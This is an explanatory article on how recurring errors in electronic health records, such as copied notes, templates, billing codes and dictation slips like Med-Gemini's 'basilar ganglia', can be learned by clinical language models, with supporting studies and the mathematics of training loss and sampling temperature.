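# Medical language models and errors in their training records

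## How do patient records get into a medical language model?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient, containing notes, diagnoses, test results, drugs and billing codes. A clinical language model is one built for, or used on, medical text or sequences of medical events. These models draft radiology reports, summarise charts and estimate the risk that a patient will return to hospital. Many of them were trained on EHRs, which contain mistakes, some repeated in the same form thousands of times, and the models may learn those mistakes too. Google encountered such a case in 2024, involving a single word in a report on a brain scan.

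### The "basilar ganglia" case

In May 2024 Google introduced Med-Gemini, a group of models it had made by training its general Gemini model further on medical data. One of them, Med-Gemini-3D, writes reports on CT scans. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) shows one of its head-scan reports beside a radiologist's report on the same scan. The model's report includes the phrase "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is an area of tissue that died when its blood supply failed, so the phrase describes an old stroke. The brain has basal ganglia, which help with movement and learning, and a basilar artery, which carries blood to the brainstem, but it has no basilar ganglia.

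Bryan Moore, a neurologist who researches AI, spotted the phrase and told Google. According to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the company changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without saying so, left the paper unchanged, and told Moore that the word was a typo. After Moore complained in public, Google restored the original wording and added a caption. In it, Corrado and Barral (*Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, 2024) explain that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from the training data, and that the meaning of the report is unchanged. The paper still had the phrase when The Verge published its story in August 2025.

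According to the same caption, the model had found an old stroke that the radiologist missed. The radiologist's report mentions shrinkage of the brain and chronic changes in the white matter, but not the stroke. By Google's account, then, the model was correct about the finding but used the wrong name for it.

Doctors who spoke to The Verge were more concerned. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at Providence, which runs 51 hospitals, said, "Two letters, but it's a big deal." Strokes in the two places usually need quite different treatment, and a busy reader might miss the error. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was much more likely to be a hallucination than a typo.

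Outsiders cannot confirm Google's explanation, because the CT reports that the model learned from are private and Google's caption gives no count of how often "basilar ganglia" occurs in them. Some evidence supports it, though. Med-Gemini-3D worked from the scan, yet two whole sentences of its report match the radiologist's word for word, including "no bleed, mass effect, midline shift or abnormal intracranial fluid is seen". The model had evidently learned these stock phrases from the 657,719 scans with reports on which Google trained it, and it could have learned a common misspelling the same way. The model did sometimes invent findings, such as bleeds and cysts, and these made up about half of the most serious faults when one radiologist graded its reports on 92 head scans. But a name that is wrong by a few letters, attached to what Google describes as a real lesion, looks more like a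 learned spelling than an invented finding.

### Three routes from the chart to the model

An electronic health record (EHR) holds free text and coded entries. The free text includes progress notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports, which clinicians type, dictate or paste together from earlier notes. The coded entries record diagnoses, blood tests and drugs using codes from fixed lists. Either part can contain a wrong diagnosis, but only the free text can contain a wrong word.

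A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, a large set of numbers. Training adjusts these step by step to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text, without checking whether that text is accurate about the patient.

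Patient records can reach a model during pretraining, during fine-tuning, or when somebody uses it. NYUTron, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues built at the NYU Langone hospitals in New York, received records at all three stages (*Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, 2023).

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict tokens across a huge body of data. The NYU team collected 7.25 million notes on 387,144 patients, written at four hospitals between January 2011 and May 2020 and totaling about 4.1 billion words. They hid random words in these notes and trained the model to fill them in, which is a variant of predicting the next token.

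Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples of the wanted output. Here the examples were notes with a known outcome, such as whether the patient came back within 30 days, died in hospital, or had an insurance claim refused. Each of the five sets held between 51 and 87 million words. Med-Gemini-3D also took in its CT reports at this stage, but its wanted output was the report itself. A model that learns to write reports is trained to imitate the wording of its examples, including misspellings, which a model that only gives a risk score would not repeat.

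A model can read a patient's records at the time of use without being trained on them. The NYU team connected the finished model to the hospital's record system, where it read each discharge note when the physician signed it and estimated the patient's risk of readmission. This was a trial, and the estimates did not affect anyone's care. The equivalent with a chatbot is to put the patient's chart in the prompt. This does not change the model's parameters, so the model does not retain the chart's contents after the session ends.

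Hospitals can get better predictions by training models on their own notes. Jiang and colleagues found that NYUTron's median score for ranking patients by readmission risk was 2.37% to 3.23% higher than that of models trained only on non-clinical text. When they tested the model at sites in Manhattan and Brooklyn, fine-tuning on notes from the same site worked better than fine-tuning on notes from the other. So a model learns something specific to the site its notes come from. The study did not test whether the model also learns local mistakes, but training cannot distinguish those from local habits.

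A model can also repeat errors in the records it reads while in use, even if its training data was flawless. Shah told The Verge about a note in which somebody had entered a pathology result as negative when it was positive for cancer. An AI tool read the notes and kept passing on the wrong result. Correcting the chart helps the next time a model reads it, but a mistake in the model's parameters stays until somebody retrains the model or blocks the output.

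### Random, systematic and inherited errors

Random errors have no consistent direction. A nurse making typing errors may record one patient's weight too high and the next one's too low. Systematic errors recur in the same direction in similar situations, so more data does not average them out. Writing "basilar" for "basal" is a systematic error if it is as common as Google's caption implies.

Suppose that each recorded value of a measured quantity equals the true value plus a fixed bias *b* and random noise with standard deviation σ. The average over *n* independent records then differs from the true value by *b* plus a random error of roughly σ/√*n*. With 100 million records, the random error shrinks to a ten-thousandth of σ, but *b* stays the same. Training a language model is more complicated than taking an average, but this is why a medical dataset's size offers little protection against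 recurring mistakes.

Missing entries can be systematic as well. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) note in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, a paper from the records company Epic, that hospitals consistently record deaths on their premises but may miss deaths at home unless somebody reports them. Missed deaths always lower the recorded death rate, so doubling the number of patients would not bring it any closer to the true one.

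An inherited error is a mistake that a model makes because its training records contained it. The cancer result in Shah's example does not count, since the tool read it in a chart. Inherited errors are hard to prove. The phrase "basilar ganglia" would look the same whether the model learned it from training reports or made it up, so calling it inherited requires knowing what those reports contained. Critics call the phrase a hallucination and Google calls it a mis-transcription, but they may disagree only about where it came from.

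### Models that learned from hospital text

Most of the early clinical language models were trained on published research papers or on MIMIC, a family of public hospital datasets from Boston that are de-identified (stripped of names and other identifying details). A few university hospitals had enough notes to train their own models. The University of Florida built GatorTron, which had 8.9 billion parameters according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields. NYUTron followed in 2023 with only 109 million. Both are now mainly of historical interest as products, but they remain useful as experiments because their builders knew exactly which notes were in the training data.

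The Florida group went on to develop GatorTronGPT, which can write text, and then GatorOnco, described in *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026). The fine-tuning sets listed for GatorOnco are a public collection of medical reasoning problems and a set of questions and answers drawn from treatment guidelines, neither of which consists of patient notes. But the code released with it includes scripts for training GatorTronGPT and for merging models. Merging combines the parameters of separately trained models into one, which matters when tracing an error because the merged model can retain what one of the original models learned from hospital notes, even if its own fine-tuning data contain none.

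Models that write radiology reports are the other large group. They need images paired with reports, which hospitals have. Besides the CT scans, Google's researchers used 231,483 chest X-ray images from MIMIC and another 132,680 from an academic hospital in Illinois. They saw it as an advantage that most of this material came with free text, because it saved them the expense of having experts label it. It also means that training treated the wording of the original reports as correct, whether or not it was accurate.

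### Epic's Curiosity models

The largest published effort to train on patient records uses no prose. Epic sells electronic health record software, and health systems that use it can pool de-identified records in a database called Cosmos, which covered more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems in August 2025. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the first models trained on Cosmos, the Comet models, which Epic later renamed Curiosity. A larger successor came out in 2026.

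| | First series | Curiosity-0826-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Described by | Waxler and colleagues | Nagarathnam and colleagues |
| Patients in the training data | 118 million | 172 million |
| Tokens in the training data | 151 billion | 289 billion |
| Parameters (largest model) | 1 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Tokens the model can take in at once | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Includes children | No | Yes |

A Curiosity model treats a patient's history as a chronological sequence of events. The newer model has a vocabulary of 14,704 tokens, which stand for things like a diagnosis code, a blood test, a range of values for the result, or the passing of six months. Low-dose aspirin, for example, takes three tokens, one for each part of its international drug code. Given a history, the model generates one event after another to produce a possible future for the patient. To estimate the chance that a patient will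 die within 30 days, Nagarathnam and colleagues had the model generate 60 such futures and calculated the share in which the patient died.

A model of this kind doesn't generate words, so it cannot write "basilar ganglia". It can, however, generate a diagnosis code that clinicians enter too freely, or leave out a death that nobody recorded. Before training, Epic drops impossible values, such as a systolic blood pressure above 370, but this does not remove wrong diagnoses, which are possible values. The paper acknowledges that documentation defines the outcomes in its tests and may not match what happened to the patient. For example, the model scores 0.942 out of a possible 1 at ranking hospital inpatients by their risk of dying within 30 days, but the test counts only recorded deaths.

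Since February 2026, researchers at organisations that take part in Cosmos have been able to use the first Curiosity series. Epic makes Cosmos data available only to health systems that contribute to it. Nagarathnam and colleagues write that the models still need further work, including tests on new patients as they arrive and checks in each local setting, before routine clinical use. For now, an error in these models would therefore reach researchers before it affected clinical care.

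### General assistants

As far as outsiders can tell, the developers of general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and the standard version of Gemini do not pretrain them on hospital records in any quantity. Privacy law keeps identifiable notes inside hospitals, and even MIMIC is available only to researchers who sign a data use agreement. The assistants' medical knowledge comes mostly from textbooks, journal articles and websites.

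Vendors disclose little about whether their models were trained on patient records, so outsiders have to infer it from who can access the records. The large commercial developers describe their pretraining data in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and sometimes users' conversations, and do not publish full lists of datasets. Some patient text probably does get in. Published case reports describe real patients, and a person who pastes a discharge letter into a consumer chatbot may be adding it to future training data, depending on the vendor's terms and the account settings. Contracts between hospitals and vendors commonly rule out training on the hospitals' data.

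Developers disclose more about the training data of models they present as medical, but they still leave gaps. Google listed each of Med-Gemini's training sets with counts, but described the source of its CT reports only as three hospital regions in the United States. Fine-tuning can also turn a general model into one trained on patient records quite quickly. Med-Gemini began as Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google added the hospital reports during fine-tuning.

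General models mostly receive patient records in the prompt. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a typical recent study, tested five families of open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,664 questions about 183 patients who were having breast cancer screening or treatment. The models received each patient's full history and had to find the answer in it. Google's companion paper on Med-Gemini, *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), used a similar test, in which the model had to find a single fact in a long record. A hospital that buys such an assistant can control which charts it reads, but usually has to rely on the vendor's word about what the model was trained on.

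## Which errors recur in medical records?

Researchers have checked medical records against the patient's memory, an observer in the room, or another part of the same chart, so there is no single error rate. The rates below range from a few percent to 98%, and much of the spread comes from what each study counted.

### Mistakes that patients find

In 2017, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed patients at three US health systems that let people read their doctors' notes online, and published the results in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (2020). Of the 136,815 patients invited, 29,656 replied. The analysis covers the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about mistakes. Of these, 21.1% had at some point found something they thought was a mistake, not counting misspellings and typing errors. Among those who had, 42.3% called the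 worst mistake serious, including the 9.9% who called it very serious.

The one-in-five figure is the share of readers who reported a mistake, so the share of notes in which patients see one is lower. Among people who had read a single note, 9.9% reported a mistake, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more. Only 21.7% of the people invited replied, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to reply. Bell and colleagues did not check the reports against the charts, and patients overlook errors that take medical training to spot, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Two smaller surveys found lower rates, with 26 of 210 patients (12.4%) reporting errors in *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* and 79 of 445 (17.8%) in *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*.

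Bell and colleagues could classify 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The most common involved diagnoses (27.5%), followed by medical history (23.9%) and drugs or allergies (14.0%). In 6.5% of cases the notes concerned the wrong patient, and in 3.4% the wrong side of the body. One patient's chart listed lung cancer, but the patient had actually had a collapsed lung in 1976. Another patient had a history of DCIS, a very early form of breast cancer that has not spread. Somebody had expanded the abbreviation to "disseminated cancer", which means cancer that has spread, and a physician who read the note sent condolences.

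### How much of a note is copied

Copy-forward means pasting or importing text from an earlier note into a new one. A hospital doctor may have to write a full note on the same patient every day, even though most of the history has not changed, so copying saves a lot of typing.

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured duplicate text in all 104 million notes that staff of the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote on adults from 2015 to 2020. It counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Of the 33 billion words, 50.1% were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. The method misses paraphrases and picks up some template text that several authors share.

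*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examined 60,127 notes from an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. The study could distinguish copied text from template text because Epic's software logs the source of every character in a note. In notes by residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from templates, and the doctor typed or dictated the remaining 16%. Copied text grew from 42% of the text in residents' notes in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while typed and dictated text fell from 18% to 9%.

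A reviewer then compared the copied parts of 173 residents' notes with drug charts, orders, scan reports and other primary data. The reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86% of the notes had at least one. *From Sentiment to Signal* cites an earlier hospital audit that found errors in 58% of notes with copied content.

The Portland figure does not prove that copying caused the errors, since the reviewer checked only copied text and had no typed text for comparison. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving, and a doctor typing a plan from scratch can make the same mistake. Another 28% contradicted the chart. The remaining 11% were statements that had once been true. For example, one note recorded that the team was stopping a heart drug because the patient had improved, but the patient had since worsened and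 the team had restarted the drug. Only this last type, which copying would be most likely to produce, became more common as the share of copied text rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22).

Every clinician interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* said that copying can make notes less accurate, and some admitted forgetting to update what they had pasted.

### Does copying lead to wrong diagnoses?

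The most often cited study on this question is Singh, Giardina and colleagues' *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (2013). They searched 212,165 primary care visits from 2006 and 2007 for patients who unexpectedly came back or went into hospital within 14 days. Physicians read the charts of those patients and of a comparison sample, and confirmed 190 missed, delayed or wrong diagnoses. In 7.4% of these cases (about 14), the practitioner had pasted earlier progress notes into the note for the visit. Copying mistakes contributed to the diagnostic error in 35.7% of the cases with pasted notes (about five), or 2.6% of all 190.

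*EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety* (Dean, 2018), a commentary on a US government safety site, misstates this figure. It reports that reviewers attributed more than 35% of the errors to copying, which is over ten times too high. The correct figure may understate the share today, because copying has grown so much since 2007. Better evidence is scarce. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and Michel, 2017), a systematic review that Dean cites, found only one other study linking copying to patients' outcomes. In that study, lifestyle advice did less to improve the blood sugar of people with diabetes when the doctor had copied the advice from an earlier note.

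*Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) describes a 77-year-old woman with ovarian cancer who had once had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The doctor who admitted her wrote that she would receive heparin to prevent clots, but nobody ordered it. The next doctor pasted the plan into a new note, which reappeared on four consecutive days, and senior doctors signed it each time. Two days after going home, she returned with another embolism. Copying did not cause the missing order, but anyone who read the notes that week would have thought she was getting the drug.

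### One wrong entry over ten years

*Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes a patient whose record wrongly listed a pulmonary embolism. The 78-year-old man came to an emergency department with chest pain, and his past medical history included "PE," an abbreviation doctors use for pulmonary embolism. After tests ruled out a heart problem, the physician ordered a CT scan to look for a new clot. The patient then said that he had never had a clot and had never taken blood thinners.

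The physician found the same history in notes from several years before and on the problem list, the summary of a patient's conditions that clinicians tend to read first. The letters "PE" had first appeared almost ten years earlier, when they clearly stood for "physical examination". Somebody had probably pasted them under the wrong heading, and later authors repeated the mistake. By the time the man reached the emergency department, the embolism appeared in many notes and nothing in the record contradicted it.

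Copying a diagnosis into later notes adds no evidence that it is true. Let *o* be the odds, before anyone reads the chart, that a patient has had an embolism. Let λ be how many times more likely a doctor is to record an embolism in a patient who had one than in a patient who did not. One entry raises the odds to *o* × λ. If *n* doctors independently question the patient and each records an embolism, the odds become *o* × λⁿ. But a doctor who pastes the old entry will paste it whether or not it is true, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1 and they stay at *o* × λ.

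Suppose that *o* is 1 to 100 and λ is 20. A single entry brings the probability to about 17%. Three independent entries bring it to almost 99%, but an original and two copies leave it at about 17%, even though the reader sees three notes in either case.

Notes by different people can still share copied text. In the Pennsylvania records, 45.9% of the duplicated text came from another author. Epic logs where text came from, but the log can credit someone who copied a passage instead of the person who first wrote it. Copies of an error can also easily outnumber its correction. The emergency physician added a line saying that the patient had never had an embolism, but Hirschtick wondered whether the next author would copy that line or one of the many older lines saying the opposite.

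### Errors that recur across patients

Copying repeats an error within a record, as it did with the false embolism in one man's chart, but it does not put the same error into other people's records, where the errors will concern other diseases. Other causes produce the same kind of error in many charts, which makes those errors systematic. Copying also causes some systematic errors, because text that nobody updates always describes the patient's earlier condition.

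| Cause | Typical wrong entry | Consistent direction across patients |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | A treatment that has stopped still appears in the plan | Yes, towards the past; the content varies |
| Templates | Findings from an examination that nobody did | Yes, usually towards "normal" |
| Billing | A diagnosis or detail that supports payment | Yes, towards whatever the payer rewards |
| Allergy labels | A penicillin allergy that nobody has tested | Yes, towards allergy |
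| Problem and drug lists | An old drug remains or a new one is missing | Partly; old entries linger |
| Dictation | A similar-sounding word | Yes, for each confusable pair of words |
| Deaths outside hospital | No date of death | Yes, towards survival |
| Sceptical wording | "Claims" in place of "reports" | Yes, against patients whom clinicians doubt |

**Templates.** The best evidence comes from *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019). Observers shadowed nine emergency physicians in training through 180 visits at two hospitals and made audio recordings. The physicians believed the study was about how they used their time. Across these visits, their notes listed questions about symptoms in 1,961 body systems, such as the heart or the skin, and the recordings confirmed 755 of them (38.5%). Part of the gap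 comes from a stock sentence saying that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as covering all 14 systems. Without it, the confirmed share was 54.2%. For physical examinations, observers confirmed 760 of 1,429 systems (53.2%).

Unconfirmed entries were more common for parts of the body unrelated to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers could not confirm 27 of the 33 ear, nose and throat examinations in the notes, compared with 3 of the 55 abdominal or genital examinations. The physicians had mostly examined the relevant part of the body and let the standard text fill in the rest. This makes the errors less dangerous to the patient being treated, but for anyone who later uses the notes as data, "normal throat" is weak evidence that a doctor looked at the throat.

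**Billing.** Templates took this shape partly because of payment rules. In 1995 the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, tied doctors' fees to what they documented, including the number of body systems they covered. It has since dropped that count from the fee rules for most visits, but doctors' habits have been slower to change. *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, a study based on observing and interviewing surgical teams, quotes a senior surgeon as saying, "A good note is one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!"

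Billing can also affect which diagnoses a clinic records. Bell and colleagues surveyed patients, some of whom had found codes for conditions they did not have. Clinics have a reason to record more diagnoses where an insurer pays more for sicker patients, but the rate of false entries is hard to establish because more complete charts also raise the number of recorded diagnoses.

**Allergy labels.** About 10% of US patients report a penicillin allergy, but fewer than 1% of the population are truly allergic, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so about nine in ten labels are wrong. Many date from a childhood rash that had another cause, and most people who were allergic lose the allergy within about ten years. False labels accumulate because removing one takes a test or a careful history, and they lead doctors to prescribe other antibiotics that may work less well.

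Allergy information can also be missing from clinical notes. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* reports an audit of 88 patients, in which the nurses' drug chart had allergy information for 94.3% of patients and the clinical notes for only 25.0%. The information was only in the drug chart for 62 patients and only in the notes for one. A model that saw only the notes would lack most of this information.

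Hirschtick cites a study that found discrepancies in almost 40% of patients' drug lists. Bell's respondents described drugs listed as current that they had stopped taking, missing new prescriptions and, in one case, a dose that was wrong by a factor of ten. Social history also goes out of date. One chart still described a patient as a social drinker after six years of sobriety, and each new doctor believed it.

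**Dictation.** Bell and colleagues cite an error rate of 7% for notes that doctors dictate to speech-recognition software. This rate counts wrong words in drafts before anyone corrects them, so signed notes contain far fewer. The remaining errors tend to be real words that a spelling checker accepts, such as "basilar" for "basal". Because the software chooses words from their sound and the neighbouring words, it can make the same mistake for many speakers.

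Epic's researchers described how hospitals miss deaths that happen at home. The size of this gap varies with how often a hospital checks its records against official death registers. Until a hospital checks, the chart of a patient who died at home looks like that of a living patient who has stopped coming. Hirschtick mentions a patient whose record contained dietary and follow-up instructions dated after the patient's death.

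**Wording that discounts the patient.** Akinlade (2026), in *Scaling injustice*, a psychiatrist's essay on dissociative identity disorder, argues that phrases such as "patient claims multiple identities" present one clinician's doubt to the next clinician as fact. People with the disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory, wait 6 to 12 years on average for the diagnosis. Akinlade does not measure how often such wording occurs or how much of the delay it causes. Copying may help the wording persist, and two of the residents interviewed for *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* said that copy-forward carries bias and stigma from note to note. This is the hardest category to call an error, because "claims" can accurately report what the patient said while wrongly implying doubt about it.

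### When is an entry wrong?

The error rate depends heavily on whether missing information counts as an error. *Medical errors in primary care clinics*, an audit of 1,753 records from 12 Malaysian clinics, found documentation errors in 98.0% of the records and diagnostic errors in 3.6%, but the auditors could not judge the diagnosis from 61.9% of them. Omissions outnumber false statements in other settings too. *Lost in transcription* compared discussion on surgical ward rounds with the written notes. The notes left out nearly a third of the points that could seriously affect care, and they recorded at least one plan incorrectly for 11% of patients. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* examined 49 recorded visits to US veterans' clinics and found that 31 notes accurately reflected the issues the patient had raised, while 21 accurately reflected those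 the clinician had raised.

A three-line note may be incomplete but still enough for a surgeon who knows the patient, even if it would be of little use to a stranger. A discharge summary may also contain an unsupported statement, meaning one found nowhere else in the chart. Such a statement can still be true, because the doctor may have learned it in conversation. AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, add omissions and false statements of their own.

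Other entries were accurate when written but out of date when copied into later notes. A Portland resident correctly wrote "No new imaging" one day, but the phrase reappeared in a note two days later, after two X-rays. A reviewer can't find this error by checking the sentence alone. They need the date it was first written, which copying usually hides.

Other entries are correct for their original purpose but can mislead when used for another. Humphries, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Natural language processing-driven knowledge graphs for transformative public health intelligence*, point out that coding systems in emergency care require a single main diagnosis. If a man who is drinking heavily after an eviction comes in with self-inflicted cuts, the code may record only the cuts. The code is valid for counting injuries, but a researcher who used it to study alcohol or homelessness would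 miss him. It is also hard to check the record for care he needed but did not get, because missed care often leaves no entry.

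## How does training turn a recurring error into a model's habit?

Most recurring errors appear in only some of the records that could contain them. For example, some radiologists' reports may have "basilar" where others have the correct "basal". How often a model repeats such an error depends mainly on how common it is in similar training text and on how the software picks words from the model's predictions.

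### What training rewards

For each token in the training text, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the model gave it a probability of 100%, the penalty is zero. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the parameters to make it as small as possible. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as

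L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)]

where *x* is a piece of text drawn from the training data, p̂(*x*) is the probability that the model gives it, and E means the average over all such pieces.

Suppose that at a certain point in a report radiologists write either "basal" or "basilar", and that "basilar" has a share *q*. If the model gives "basilar" a probability *r*, the average penalty at that point is

−*q* log *r* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *r*)

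The average penalty is smallest when *r* equals *q*. If *q* is 30%, a model that also gives "basilar" a probability of 30% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gave it only 1% would write better reports, but its average penalty would be 1.39, so further training would push the probability up towards 30%.

The same holds for any number of options. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a learner with unlimited data learns the average of the people who wrote the data. If it draws its answers at random from that average, it cannot do better than the best of those people.

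Real models have limited data, but large ones are fairly well calibrated after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that, before later training, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often its answers were right. They list the copying of errors from training data under "garbage in, garbage out" and consider it too obvious to need a formal proof.

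### Random errors and consistent errors

If a model copies the frequencies in its data, it will seldom reproduce any particular random error, because random errors are spread over many different wrong answers and each one stays rare, while a consistent error repeats the same wrong answer often enough for the model to pick it up.

Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on image classifiers, because they can control exactly how many labels are wrong. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image they added 100 with random labels, and the best network still recognised over 90% of new digits. Since some random labels are right by chance, the correct digit received about 11 of every 101 labels and each wrong digit about 10. With plenty of data, that small lead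 was enough for the network to learn the correct digit. Each training step averages the adjustments from a batch of examples, and those from random labels point in different directions and mostly cancel.

Rolnick and colleagues then made one wrong label more common than the other wrong labels. Accuracy stayed high until that label was nearly as common as the correct one.

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, compared random and recurring label errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Wrong labels were random in one version of the data, while in the other they were always the next class on the list, so every mislabelled cat became a deer.

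| Share of training labels that are wrong | Accuracy, random errors | Accuracy, one consistent error per class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.30% | 94.17% |
| 9% | 95.11% | 94.15% |
| 23% | 90.18% | 91.28% |
| 33% | 89.19% | 87.99% |
| 50% | 85.35% | 40.72% |

When up to a third of the labels were wrong, consistent errors did about as much harm as random ones. When half were wrong, cats were labelled "cat" and "deer" equally often, so the training data no longer favoured the right answer, and accuracy collapsed. A consistent error therefore does most of its damage when it is about as common as the correct entry, and a rare one may do little.

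Language models show the same pattern, but they also keep a trace of the random errors. Peng and Jin trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on web text in which they had replaced half the tokens to be predicted with random ones. Its loss on clean text rose by 0.72, from 2.87 to 3.59. That is close to the 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) expected if the model had learned English just as well and then halved every probability to make room for the noise. This suggests the model learned that half of all tokens are random, but because the noise was spread over some 50,000 possible tokens, no single wrong one became likely.

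Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favour correct solutions more than their frequency in the training data would predict. He trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. When the errors all followed one false rule, a model of that size gave it 48.8%, and models of up to 3 billion parameters also stayed near 50%. When 60% of the solutions were false, the models favoured the false one in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% were false, they favoured it in 90%.

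The preference for correct answers was therefore small, and it disappeared when the errors were consistent. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, however, the models somewhat favoured the correct rule over a false one that altered only the first step of each problem, and he has no explanation for this. His models are far smaller than commercial ones, and arithmetic has a logic that helps a model find the right answer. The spelling of an anatomical term has no such logic, so there is less reason to expect a model to favour "basal" unless it sees that spelling more often.

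### How temperature changes the error rate

The software picks each token in the report using the model's probabilities and a setting called temperature, *T*, which controls how strongly it favours likely tokens. At *T* = 1, it draws tokens with exactly the probabilities the model assigns. Lowering *T* raises the chance of picking the most likely tokens, and as *T* approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely one, which is known as greedy decoding.

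With two possible entries, a wrong one with share *q* and a correct one with share 1 − *q*, a model that has learned the shares exactly writes the wrong entry with probability

q^(1/T) / (q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T))

The software raises the odds of an error to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the sampling temperature. At *T* = 0.5 it squares them, so odds of 3 to 7 become 9 to 49.

| Share of records with the error | Model's error rate at *T* = 1 | At *T* = 0.5 | Always the likeliest entry |
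|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 0% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 100% |

A low temperature makes an error rarer in the model's output than in its training records if a minority of the records contain it, and more common if most of them do. Near the halfway point, a small change in the records can have a large effect. If the share of records containing an error rises from 45% to 55%, a model using greedy decoding goes from never making the error to always making it.

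A model's most likely answer can be more accurate than the people it learned from. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, but stayed close to 20% when sampling at *T* = 1. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result in chess, where a model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near zero. Both results depend on people making different mistakes. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case the most common answer can be wrong.

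Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give an example of the opposite effect. They imagine a dataset of photographs with twice as many nurses as doctors, where nothing in the photographs shows which is which. A model that samples labels from the probabilities it has learned calls two-thirds of new people nurses, but one that always picks the most likely label calls all of them nurses. If the second model's labels enter the next training set, the imbalance grows.

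A single "basilar ganglia" in a published report is not enough to tell which of these happened at Google. If the software always picked the most likely token, "basilar" must have been more likely than "basal" at that point in the sentence. If it sampled, "basilar" could have come up by chance even if it was much less likely. Generating the report many times and counting how often each word appears would help distinguish these cases.

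### Errors that belong to one clinic

A model predicts each token from the text before it, so whether it repeats an error depends on how common the error is in similar charts. Suppose one clinic writes 7% of all notes, 70% of its notes contain a certain error, and no other clinic makes that error. The error then appears in 4.9% of all notes. If the model could not tell this clinic's notes from others, greedy decoding would remove the error completely.

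If the model can recognise the clinic's style, the error's share is 70% on those charts and zero everywhere else. Greedy decoding then puts the error in every note that resembles the clinic's and in no others. The error therefore appears in 7% of all notes, which is more than the clinic's own staff produced. At *T* = 0.5 the figure is 5.9%. An error that looks rare across a health system can thus be routine for one clinic's patients.

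Models do pick up such clues, sometimes ones that people miss. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes image networks that identified with 100% accuracy whether a portable chest X-ray came from a hospital's wards or its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one set of images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was also more common in one group than the other, so a network could use the scanner as a clue to the diagnosis.

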